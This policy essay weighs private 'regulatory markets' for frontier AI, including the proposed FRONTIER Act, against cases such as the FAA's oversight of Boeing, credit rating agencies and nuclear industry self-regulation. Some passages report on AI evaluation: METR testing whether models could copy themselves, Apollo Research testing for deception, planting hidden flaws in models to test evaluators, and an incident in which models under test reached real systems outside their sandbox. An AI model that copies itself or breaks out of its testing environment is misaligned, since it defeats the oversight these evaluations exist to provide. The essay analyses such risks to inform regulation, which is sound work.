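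Bova and colleagues also compare the private market with a government regulator that has the same 60% chance of catching unsafe companies. The government deters all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but the private regulators do not. The private market does better only where the risks are low enough that society would prefer companies to move fast, because private regulators lose interest there while the government continues to slow companies down.

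This argument is about avoiding unnecessary regulation, and it assumes that the government is as skilled as the private regulators. The private regulators' advantage also shrinks when AI companies can do serious harm to outsiders, because slowing down a harmless project then matters much less than stopping a dangerous one. The comparison therefore gives people who worry about catastrophic risks from frontier AI little reason to favour private regulators.

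### Compliance technology in finance

Finance provides the closest thing to a real test of the innovation argument. After the 2008 crisis, governments required banks to run stress tests, assess more risks and report their trades in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks needed to automate this work, and private firms supplied most of the tools, using large-scale data analysis and machine learning. The industry became known as "RegTech".

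This supports the first part of Hadfield and Clark's argument, since new legal duties created demand and private companies responded with new technology. But by their own account, the technology mostly digitized existing rules and automated the paperwork. Suppose a bank has to file 100,000 reports a year at $50 each. Software that cuts the cost to $5 each saves the bank $4.5 million a year, whether or not anybody can use the reports to predict the next crisis. The banks were the customers, so vendors predictably concentrated on reducing the banks' costs.

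Regulators had more ambitious hopes. In 2014 the Bank of England's chief economist described his dream of a set of monitors "tracking the global flow of funds in close to real time". By 2021 there had been some experiments with such tools. But a supervisor looking for dangers across the financial system needs a different product from a bank trying to file its reports cheaply, and vendors had far fewer supervisors than banks to sell to.

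Hadfield and Clark would give private firms a larger job than they had in finance. A licensed regulator would have to turn a required outcome into technical requirements rather than just automate rules the government had written, which might lead to more inventive work. We can't tell from finance whether it would, because the firms selling compliance software did not lose a licence if the banks' risks grew out of control.

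### Where AI evaluation methods came from

AI companies, nonprofits and governments have all developed ways of testing and controlling AI models, and none of them needed a regulatory market to do it:

| Method | Who developed it | Who mainly paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training models on people's ratings of their behaviour | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI's donors and DeepMind's owner, Google |
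| Red-teaming of language models | AI companies, later with outside help | AI companies |
| Tests of whether a model can copy itself | METR | Donors |
| Inspect, free software for building and running tests | The British AI Security Institute | Taxpayers |

Hadfield and Clark call the first two methods ideal examples of regulatory technology, and want an independent industry to take over at least part of this work. The companies invested in human ratings partly because the method also made their chatbots more useful. They have less commercial reason to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Their record on methods that improve the product therefore does not show that they would invest enough in methods that only reveal dangers.

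METR, a nonprofit, grew out of the evaluation team at Paul Christiano's research centre. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked on AI safety at OpenAI. They moved from an AI company to independent oversight, as Clark and Hadfield hoped people would, without a guaranteed market to attract them.

METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could carry out a plan to copy themselves. According to Bova, the models could not complete the plan but managed many of its steps. A test that recorded only whether the whole plan succeeded would have missed this partial progress and given less warning that later models might succeed. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, has done similar work, and Google DeepMind used such methods when it evaluated its Gemini models.

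The methods spread quickly because their inventors shared them. The British institute could give Inspect away, and METR could publish its methods, because neither depended on selling them. Anyone who wants to build a new test with Inspect can start from working software. A private regulator that needed client fees to repay the money it borrowed to develop a test would have had reason to share less. Advocates of regulatory markets tend to overlook this advantage of public and charitable funding.

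Hadfield and Clark could reply that donors and one government institute provide too little money, and that the funds they expect licensing to attract would pay for more engineers and longer tests. But licensing could change what groups such as METR work on, because a regulator that must earn fees this year has less reason to spend five years on a method that may fail.

Governments lagged behind at first. A British government review that Bova cites, written before the institute existed, found that official audits mostly checked whether companies followed procedures. Academics, nonprofits and industry did more to measure how AI systems affected people, while the companies themselves did most of the expensive technical testing. The institute's own technical tests came later and could build on this private work.

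None of these groups has solved the hardest problem, which is guaranteeing that a model is safe. METR and Apollo Research both say that testing a model's behaviour is not enough. Researchers may need ways to understand what happens inside a model, and that work could take years to produce anything a regulator could use. Investors might fund it if they expected the government to require it eventually. Otherwise, competing regulators would probably keep using the behavioural tests that were already good enough for a licence.

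The private evaluators have had more trouble getting companies to act on their findings. Apollo Research argues that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. A licensing law could provide that authority, which would make it harder for a developer to ignore a worrying result. But a law could give the same authority to a public agency, or to evaluators the government chose and paid, without making anyone compete for the developer's business.

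## How much expertise the government needs to supervise private regulators

A private regulator that could lose its licence for missing dangers has a reason to look for them, but only if the government would find out about the ones it missed. Critics can object that a government that cannot judge AI systems cannot judge the firms that assess them either. If they are right, the government's lag in expertise would still be a problem, because it would keep the government from supervising private regulators properly.

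Hadfield and Clark accept part of this objection. They write that overseeing private regulators "will still require governments to increase their own access to in-house technical ...". But they hope the government's task would be easier, because it would check results instead of designing methods and watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Both arguments are sound for much of the economy, but neither works well for frontier AI.

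### When results are easy to check

People can often judge results they could not have produced. An official who could not write a self-driving car's software can still count its crashes. Suppose again that a private regulator's clients have 150 serious crashes in 50 million miles. Clients exactly at the limit of four per million miles would have had about 200, and chance typically changes a total that size by only about 14 (the square root of 200). The official can therefore be confident that the clients' underlying crash rate is below the limit. The agency needs honest crash reports and a good statistician, but few AI experts.

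Deaths are much rarer than crashes, but a large fleet can still provide enough evidence to judge its safety. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover that distance in less than seven months.

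Frontier AI has too few developers to produce such a record for catastrophes. Suppose each developer has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any one year. The chance that n developer-years pass without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000, a supervisor needs a clean record so long that developers with a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

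0.999ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000

Five developers would need to operate for about 600 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and for 60 years to show that it is below 1 in 100. If one catastrophe occurred, the supervisor would need a record of about 4,700 developer-years, or 950 years with five developers, to be equally confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

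This calculation covers the whole industry, but the government has to decide whether each regulator should keep its licence. If five regulators had one client each, it would take 3,000 years to gather enough evidence about any one of them. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but developers replace their models every few months.

Officials who supervise private regulators of frontier AI have to judge the regulators' methods. How hard this is depends on what a regulator reports. If its red team finds a question that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, an official can ask the model the same question and have a biologist read the answer. If the red team finds nothing, the official has to decide whether the team looked in the right places, which takes much the same knowledge as running the tests.

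The government could make supervision easier by planting weaknesses for regulators to find. Suppose officials train 20 hidden weaknesses into copies of a model and ask a regulator to test them. A regulator that catches 90% of such weaknesses would typically find 18. One that catches 60% would typically find 12, and would have less than a 1 in 250 chance of finding 18 or more. The exercise could distinguish the two regulators in weeks, while their accident records might look the same for centuries. But officials would need experts to design realistic weaknesses, and they could not plant a kind that nobody had thought of.

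### Five regulators instead of 1,000 companies

In an ordinary industry, the government would need far fewer specialists to supervise private regulators than to oversee companies directly. Suppose an agency needs two specialists to oversee each company that uses AI in hiring. With 1,000 companies, it would need 2,000 specialists. If it instead assigned 20 specialists to each of ten private regulators, it would need 200. Adding another 100 to recheck one company in twenty would bring the total to 300.

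Now suppose that overseeing a frontier developer takes 20 specialists because the work is harder. Overseeing five developers would take 100. Assigning 20 specialists to supervise each of five private regulators would also take 100, and the agency would need more if it wanted to recheck any of the models itself. The government would still save some money because the developers' fees would pay for the regulators' own tests. Hadfield and Clark count this as an advantage, since that funding would not depend on government budgets. But the government would still need about as many experts, whom it supposedly cannot get.

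The case for regulatory markets assumes that the government has too little expertise to regulate AI developers directly but enough to supervise private regulators. These premises are hard to combine. A government that can find 100 specialists to supervise the private regulators of frontier AI could probably have used them to regulate the developers directly. If it can't find them, it can't supervise the private regulators properly either. Hadfield and Clark could reply that private regulators would still attract investment and invent better tests. Those benefits are a reason to want private regulators, but a different one from the government's lack of expertise.

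### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments have often relied on private technical judgment that they were poorly placed to check. Clark and Hadfield themselves use two cases, the Boeing 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies, to show the limits of mixing public and private regulation.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has delegated some of its approvals to aviation companies since 1956. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), the agency had about 950 engineers and inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, and about 80 organizations approved work on its behalf. One manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The companies' own employees give these approvals, so they are less independent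 than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be. But the FAA had to decide whether it could trust somebody else's technical judgment, as the supervisor in a regulatory market would.

The inspector general's auditors had found serious weaknesses in the FAA's oversight three years before the first crash. Boeing was the only company with a dedicated FAA office, which had about 40 staff. The FAA had left this office out of the model it used to estimate staffing needs, so it did not know whether 40 were enough. In six oversight teams, 70 of 159 engineers and inspectors had not done the minimum number of inspections for the year, partly because the guidance confused them. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 company employees who did work for the FAA, but reviewed only nine of them, when a statistically adequate sample would have been almost 60.

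Supervision also required different skills from engineering. FAA staff were used to examining designs, and now had to judge whether a company's own system for examining them was sound. Many kept to what they could easily check. About half of their 123 findings at five companies were minor, such as the use of a marketing name instead of the company's official name on a technical document. In another case, the FAA and a company took more than a year to deal with informal notes left in a project folder. A supervisor of AI regulators could easily fall into the same habit, because noticing a missing test takes much more expertise than noticing a missing form.

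The software behind the crashes, called MCAS, could push the 737 MAX's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. Wrong sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published their conclusions in the *Final Committee Report*.

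The investigation showed that Boeing knew things the FAA did not. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic", while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In 2013, one such employee agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, because describing it as new could have led to more scrutiny and pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure.

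*Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* (Fierce Electronics) reports that the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered the MCAS software. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the FAA had neither the expertise nor the staff to oversee Boeing's representatives adequately.

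The FAA lacked skill, money and will, but more skill alone would not have been enough. Hadfield and Clark call the agency's oversight "grossly underfunded". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several cases in which the FAA's technical experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers sided with the company. One case concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. Better engineers could not have made their managers listen, nor would they have known about a simulator test that Boeing had not disclosed.

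The reforms have been slow to work. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to strengthen staffing in the division that oversees Boeing. An expert panel later made 53 recommendations on Boeing's safety culture and delegated approvals, in a report the FAA published. But the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) still judged the FAA's oversight processes ineffective. Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) reports that the FAA had left 15 of 34 allegations of undue pressure unresolved for more than a year.

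### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies resemble private regulators more closely, because they are independent firms that borrowers usually choose and pay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of approved agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. For about three decades its staff approved agencies by letter, without formal criteria or regular inspections. Hadfield and Clark add that the system deliberately shielded the agencies from liability for their errors.

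A 2006 law gave the SEC the power to inspect credit rating agencies, but the SEC could not use it until June 2007, when American house prices were already falling. The law also forbade the SEC to regulate the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

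Statistics would have given a supervisor little warning. The agencies had many decades of data on corporate bonds, but many of the mortgage securities were new, and house prices had risen for most of the securities' short history. Thousands of these securities also depended on the same housing market, so their good results were closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands. A supervisor could overestimate the evidence on frontier models in the same way if their developers used similar training methods and safeguards. Even 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe would then be weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

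The main obstacle was political, because Congress did not want the SEC to judge the agencies' methods. The SEC probably lacked the skill as well, but it had little reason to hire specialists for work it had no power to do. A larger budget would not have helped much without a change in the law.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an Office of Credit Ratings inside the SEC. The office examines each registered credit rating agency every year and publishes a summary of its findings. There are about ten of these agencies, which is also the largest number of private regulators that Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising. Dodd-Frank requires the office to have enough staff, including experts in corporate, municipal and structured debt, but the FRONTIER Act sets no such requirement for the office that would license IVOs.

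But Congress kept the ban on regulating the agencies' methods. An examiner can check whether an agency follows its own procedures, but the SEC can't order it to adopt better ones. A similar ban would be much worse in frontier AI, where the supervisor would have little to judge besides the private regulators' methods.

### New Zealand's private building certifiers

New Zealand tried something close to a regulatory market for buildings. Its Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local rules with a national code that described how a building should perform. For example, outer walls had to keep out water that could damage the building, and the structural frame had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow an officially accepted design or propose another that met the code. The owner could then have the local council check the work or hire a private certifier. The Building Industry Authority,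 a public body, approved the certifiers.

In the 1990s, builders in New Zealand put up many houses with smooth, sealed cladding over frames of untreated timber. When water got behind the cladding, it could not drain or dry out, and the frames rotted. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes had the problem, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

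A requirement that a house's frame last 50 years is clear and measurable, but nobody could check whether a new house met it. A certifier that approved bad walls in 1996 would look as good as a careful one until the rot appeared several years later. Meanwhile, builders had reason to prefer whichever certifier was cheaper and quicker. Officials could have found the problem earlier only by judging the designs themselves, and a supervisor of frontier AI would likewise have to judge tests itself.

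In 2002, an official inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former head of New Zealand's civil service, found faults throughout the building process. Councils had approved leaky houses too, so private certification was not the only cause. The authority lacked the technical judgment to see how dangerous it was to combine sealed walls with untreated timber. It also lacked the will to intervene early, and responded slowly when building surveyors began to warn about rot. Lack of money does not seem to have been its main problem, since it had income from a levy on building work. The political scientist Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), emphasizes weak accountability under the new system.

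The private certifiers had to carry insurance, which should have given insurers a reason to watch them. But once the scale of the damage became clear, insurers stopped covering leaks and the certifiers went out of business. Many owners then sought compensation from their councils. The Building Act 2004 abolished the authority and moved its work to a government department. A private AI regulator could also close before anyone discovered what its tests had missed, while the models it had approved were still in use.

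### What a competent supervisor would need

The political scientist Donald Kettl studied a similar problem in government contracting. In *Sharing Power* (1993), he argued that a government that relies on private suppliers has to be a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. Competition reduces the expertise this takes when there are many sellers and the product is simple, as with office paper. The government needs more expertise when there are few sellers and the product is hard to judge. In one of Kettl's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency relied so heavily on contractors in its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites that it struggled to supervise them.

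His argument applies even more strongly to regulatory markets, because the government would not be the buyer. An agency that receives bad work from a contractor can refuse to pay. In a regulatory market the developer pays, and it may be happy with a weak test. The government would need enough expertise to notice the weakness itself, since the developer would have no wish to complain.

For ordinary uses of AI, the government might supervise private regulators well with a team made up mostly of statisticians, investigators and people who know the industry, plus a few AI engineers to check how companies collect their data. Frontier AI would need a different team. Defining "high confidence" that a model cannot help terrorists requires people who understand both biology and AI. To choose among licence applicants, officials need colleagues who have done red-teaming. To find out what a licensed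 regulator missed, they have to be able to run their own tests.

A plausible minimum for five frontier developers and five private regulators is about 60 technical staff. Thirty could work in three teams of ten, one each on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Twenty could examine the regulators, four to each, and ten could run the computers and prepare models with planted flaws. These figures are a rough guess, but they are modest compared with the 40 people the FAA had for Boeing alone. At the British AI Security Institute's rate of £660,000 per technical employee, the team would cost about £40 million a year. Britain already spends more and employs more people, so it could probably supervise such a market if its experts were willing to do the job. The American centre could not do so on its budget of $10 million a year.

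The staff would also need access to the developers' models, before release and with the safeguards switched off. If they saw only the private regulators' reports, they would depend on those regulators as much as the FAA depended on Boeing's representatives. They would also need the regulators' raw results, including those from abandoned tests, since a regulator may have dropped a test because it was useless or because it found problems that a client didn't want found.

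The Boeing case suggests further protections. Developers should have to tell the government directly about important changes to a model or its training, so that nobody can avoid scrutiny by describing a major change as a minor one. Employees of developers and private regulators need a safe way to report concerns to the government without going through their managers. When senior officials overrule their technical staff, they should have to give the legislature written reasons at the time, so that lawmakers can question the decision before an accident.

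## Too few developers for competition among regulators

Hadfield and Clark warn that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, competition among private regulators will be hard to sustain. They argue that each regulator needs several clients and must risk losing business to a rival, or it will stop investing in better methods. If every developer hires one regulator, meeting both conditions takes at least four developers, split between two regulators, and the frontier AI industry may not be much larger than that.

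### Counting the developers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act describe it in ways that are hard to reconcile. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as a step towards "a competitive market of independent verifiers", but Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, stressed in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it covers only a "handful of companies".

Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, only frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the requirement would cover "roughly five companies" but does not name them or explain the figure.

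The five developers most likely to qualify are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The bill counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer that belongs to a larger group can qualify even if its AI earns little. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass both financial tests and would qualify if they had trained a large enough model. Big Chinese companies such as Alibaba might also qualify if they do business in the United States. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't make an exact list, but the total is probably between five and ten.

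The sponsors' first draft could have given IVOs more clients. According to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have applied IVO audits to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The July bill raises the revenue test to an average of about $1.7 billion a year and adds the spending test. Even with the lower figure, the market would have been small, because few companies train models above the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, recent state laws use the same threshold.

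The under secretary could only raise the bill's thresholds, so officials could shrink the market for IVOs but not enlarge it. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants the bill to cover developers that meet only one of its two financial tests. This change makes sense for safety, but it would probably add only a few clients.

### How many regulators five developers can support

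Suppose there are N developers, each of which must hire r regulators, and a regulator needs at least m clients to survive. The developers sign rN contracts between them, and each regulator needs m of these. The number of regulators that can survive is therefore at most

rN / m

rounded down. If all clients pay the same, a regulator with m clients loses 1/m of its work when one of them leaves. For five developers, the results are as follows:

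| Regulators each developer must hire (r) | Clients a regulator needs (m) | Most regulators that can survive | Work lost when a regulator with m clients loses one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 33% |

In the first row, one regulator has three clients and the other has two. If either of the smaller regulator's clients leaves, that regulator has to close, and the larger one becomes a monopoly. The departing developer might regret this, since it could never switch again. But the smaller regulator would know that a single unhappy client could put it out of business.

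The second row has no competition. The third and fourth rows have more because each developer has to pay for two regulators.

The minimum number of clients a regulator needs depends partly on what they pay. Suppose a regulator has fixed costs of $30 million a year for staff and tools, and each client adds $8 million. At a fee of $20 million, each client contributes $12 million towards the fixed costs, so the regulator needs three clients. At a fee of $38 million, it needs only one. A developer in the bill's top tier has spent an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the higher fee would be at most about 1.2% of that.

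Five developers could therefore afford five regulators. But a regulator with one client would lose all its income if that client left, so it would have a strong reason not to report anything the client dislikes. The small number of developers is a problem mainly because it makes regulators dependent on their clients, and higher fees would not solve that dependence.

The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards against this kind of dependence when a listed company provides more than 15% of its auditor's total fees for two years in a row. A regulator that worked only for frontier developers could not keep every client below 15%, because even if it signed up all five, each would provide 20% of its fees on average. To stay below the threshold, a regulator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees. Three regulators would therefore need at least 21 developers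 if each developer hired only one regulator.

By the same arithmetic, many more regulators could compete to oversee ordinary businesses. If 1,000 companies use AI in hiring and a regulator needs 20 clients, the market can support up to 50 regulators, and losing one client reduces a regulator's work by only 5%. Bova and colleagues' model of regulatory markets, which has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, is closer to this situation than to frontier AI development.

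### Who can test frontier models

There are few organizations to choose from in 2026, and most specialize. Among the private ones, METR is best known for testing whether models can work on their own for long periods, and Apollo Research for testing whether they deceive people. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and Irregular, a company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking skills. In April 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, which had studied biological risks for Anthropic. A generous count that includes smaller security firms and research groups, but not the British and American government institutes, might reach a dozen.

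None of these specialists seems ready to assess everything the FRONTIER Act covers, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of its assessment, as long as it remains responsible for the whole. This would help new IVOs start up, but it could also make the market look more competitive than it is. If five IVOs all sent their biology work to the same specialist, a developer that switched between them would get much the same biology test each time. Applicants would have to name their subcontractors, so the under secretary could at least spot the overlap.

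The testing firm Irregular shows how several AI developers can come to depend on one specialist. Investors had put $80 million into it by September 2025, although no law required developers to hire it. In 2026, while it was serving several laboratories, some tests went wrong and models reached real computer systems outside the tests. Whoever was at fault, a mistake in a shared firm's methods can affect several developers. The firm can also correct the mistake for all of them at once, which separate testers could not do. But if a government had to suspend such a firm, its clients might have no comparable replacement.

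The number of testers could also fall. Bova and colleagues ask whether start-ups that regulate AI companies would survive financially or avoid being bought by those companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that lost its independence would lose its licence, so a developer that bought one would remove a regulator from the market. Purchases by other firms can create less obvious conflicts of interest. Deloitte now has the former Gryphon team's expertise, but it is also a large customer and business partner of Anthropic. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether those ties made Deloitte too close to the industry.

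The bill also depends on capacity growing quickly. A single licensed IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement" would start the one-year period for all five developers, even if it had room for only one client. If no other IVOs qualified during that year, four developers could face daily penalties for failing to hire one when none had room for them. A prosecutor would probably not seek these penalties, but Congress could avoid the problem by starting the period only when there was enough capacity for all five developers.

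### Large-company audit and credit ratings

A larger number of clients does not guarantee much competition either. Eight accounting firms dominated the audit of large companies in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five, and Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its role in the Enron scandal. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2008 that the remaining four audited 98% of the more than 1,500 listed companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Of the large companies it surveyed, 82% said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from. Conflict-of-interest rules narrow the choice further, because a firm generally cannot audit a company for which it does certain kinds of consulting.

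The Government Accountability Office saw no need for immediate action, so four firms may be enough for tolerable audits. But the small number makes it harder to punish any of them. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped clients evade taxes through illegal shelters. It paid $456 million, and prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial if it met certain conditions. Many observers thought the prosecutors were reluctant to risk reducing the four firms to three. A government with only two regulators of frontier AI would have even more reason to hesitate before revoking the licence of either.

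Credit ratings are similarly concentrated. About ten agencies are registered, but S&P, Moody's and Fitch account for roughly 95% of the ratings outstanding. This is so even though companies that issue bonds often buy ratings from two agencies, which makes r equal to 2 in the formula above. A government that licensed ten AI regulators might likewise find that two or three of them had nearly all the business.

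More competition did not improve the ratings either. Fitch grew from a minor agency in the 1990s into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. In their 2011 article *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. They found that as Fitch's share increased, ratings from S&P and Moody's became more generous and worse at predicting defaults.

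King expects IVOs to behave better because no developer wants one known to be slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but developers may be just as keen to avoid one known to be strict. He adds that an IVO could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work, but this depends on officials who can recognize such work.

### Ways to enlarge the market

The global market that Hadfield and Clark hope for would support more regulators at the frontier only if it brought in more developers. The leading American companies already sell their models in most of the world, and if Canada and Japan also required OpenAI to hire a licensed regulator, OpenAI would still be one client. Chinese developers would add to the total, but the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to trust the same regulators. Suppose there are six American and European developers and three Chinese ones, and each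 regulator needs three clients. The world could then support three regulators, but the American and European developers would have only two to choose from, and the Chinese developers only one.

Clients outside the frontier would help more. A regulator could assess banks' or hospitals' AI systems, or sell the annual compliance audits that the FRONTIER Act requires from its middle tier. A regulator with two frontier clients paying $20 million each would need about $93 million a year from other work to bring each of them down to 15% of its income. It would then be mainly a regulator of ordinary AI with a small frontier department. Developers would find it harder to intimidate, but its staff would learn little about biological weapons from checking a bank's loan decisions. The government would have to make sure that the frontier department kept its best people and was not neglected.

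Hadfield and Clark also mention limits on market share. With five developers, a limit of 60% would allow one regulator to have three clients and the other two. The larger regulator could not then accept a client that wanted to leave the smaller one, so the limit would prevent the switching that is supposed to keep regulators competitive. A limit of 40% would require at least three regulators, one with a single client. Such limits can stop one firm from taking over a large market, but they don't create enough work for a third firm when the market is small.

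Requiring each developer to hire two regulators would create more business for regulators. France has long required companies that publish group accounts to appoint two auditors, which has helped firms outside the largest four keep some big clients. A developer that wanted a lenient verdict on its model would also have to persuade both regulators. The drawbacks are the extra cost and the risk that each regulator relies on the other to find problems. The FRONTIER Act would allow a cheaper version, because the under secretary could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. If officials gave this work to a different IVO, smaller firms could gain experience with a developer that had not hired them.

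Another option is for the government to assign regulators to developers. A regulator would still have few clients, but none of them could threaten to leave. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a similar idea with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from assignment. Rechecking an audit of a frontier model would also be much harder than rechecking a pollution reading. Still, this is better evidence than anyone has for competition among AI regulators, and it suggests that developers should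 not choose their own regulators.

The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on the Government Accountability Office's annual market review. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, calls the review "useful and late" because a report on a concentrated market does nothing to build capacity before the duty begins. It suggests that Congress require IVOs to publish their waiting times and consider letting developers transfer valid test results between IVOs. A developer could then leave a slow regulator without repeating a year of work. But easier switching also makes a developer's threat to leave more credible, which is dangerous if a regulator has only two clients.

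### Oversight by a single private body

American nuclear power suggests that private oversight can work without competition. The companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. All American operators belong to it and fund it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies visits each plant, examines how people run it and grades it. INPO shows the grades to the operators' chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know about it.

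Emergency shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s, although better equipment and stricter government rules also contributed. Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives it much of the credit. His title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. Federal law also makes every reactor's owner contribute if damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums.

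INPO therefore has a membership that loses money when one member is careless, which competing AI regulators would lack. It also avoids the problem of too few clients, because the operators have no rival body to move to. Five AI developers could easily pay for a similar institute. A catastrophe caused by one developer's model would probably bring strict new laws for all of them, which gives them some reason to watch one another.

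AI developers have less reason than nuclear utilities to let one another inspect their operations. When the utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate regions, so an engineer from another utility usually did not work for a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods closely. The presidential commission on the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies might worry about revealing secrets to competitors.

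INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold INPO reports from the public. Confidentiality may make operators more honest, but the same practice in AI would not reduce the democratic deficit.

Even INPO sometimes needed the government regulator's help to make a company change. It had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then wrote a harsh letter to the leaders of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives soon left. The commission stations its own inspectors at every nuclear plant, but no American agency has anything comparable inside the AI companies.

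## Other ways to bring expertise into AI regulation

A government that knows too little about AI to regulate it alone has options other than competing private regulators. It could charge developers fees to fund hiring more experts, require developers to buy insurance, have a security agency examine new models, or rely on outside researchers who work inside the companies.

| Arrangement | Where the expertise comes from | How fast it can adapt | Who pays | What can go wrong |
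| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee-funded agency | Public employees | Quickly in single reviews, slowly in formal rules | Developers, through fees | The agency comes to depend on the industry |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers and their consultants | When policies come up for renewal | Developers, through premiums | Insurers misprice risks that have no loss record |
| Government model review | Security agencies | With each new model | Probably taxpayers | Reviews cause delays or come too late |
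| Embedded evaluators | Nonprofits and consulting firms | While a model is still in training | Developers or donors | Developers control what evaluators see |

### Fees for drug reviews

American drug companies used to wait years for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a new medicine, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge the companies fees, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. The first five years of fees paid for about 600 more staff. According to a 2002 report from what is now the Government Accountability Office, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

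The extra staff probably mattered more than the source of the money. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues found in 2003 that review times depended mainly on how many people the agency employed, regardless of who paid for them. Taxpayer funding could have produced much the same improvement, but Congress had not been willing to spend enough.

Critics say user fees made the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dependent on the drug industry. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. Every five years, before Congress renews the law that authorizes the fees, officials negotiate new review deadlines with the companies. At first, the agency could use the fees to speed up its decisions but not to monitor drugs after approval and find out which decisions had been wrong.

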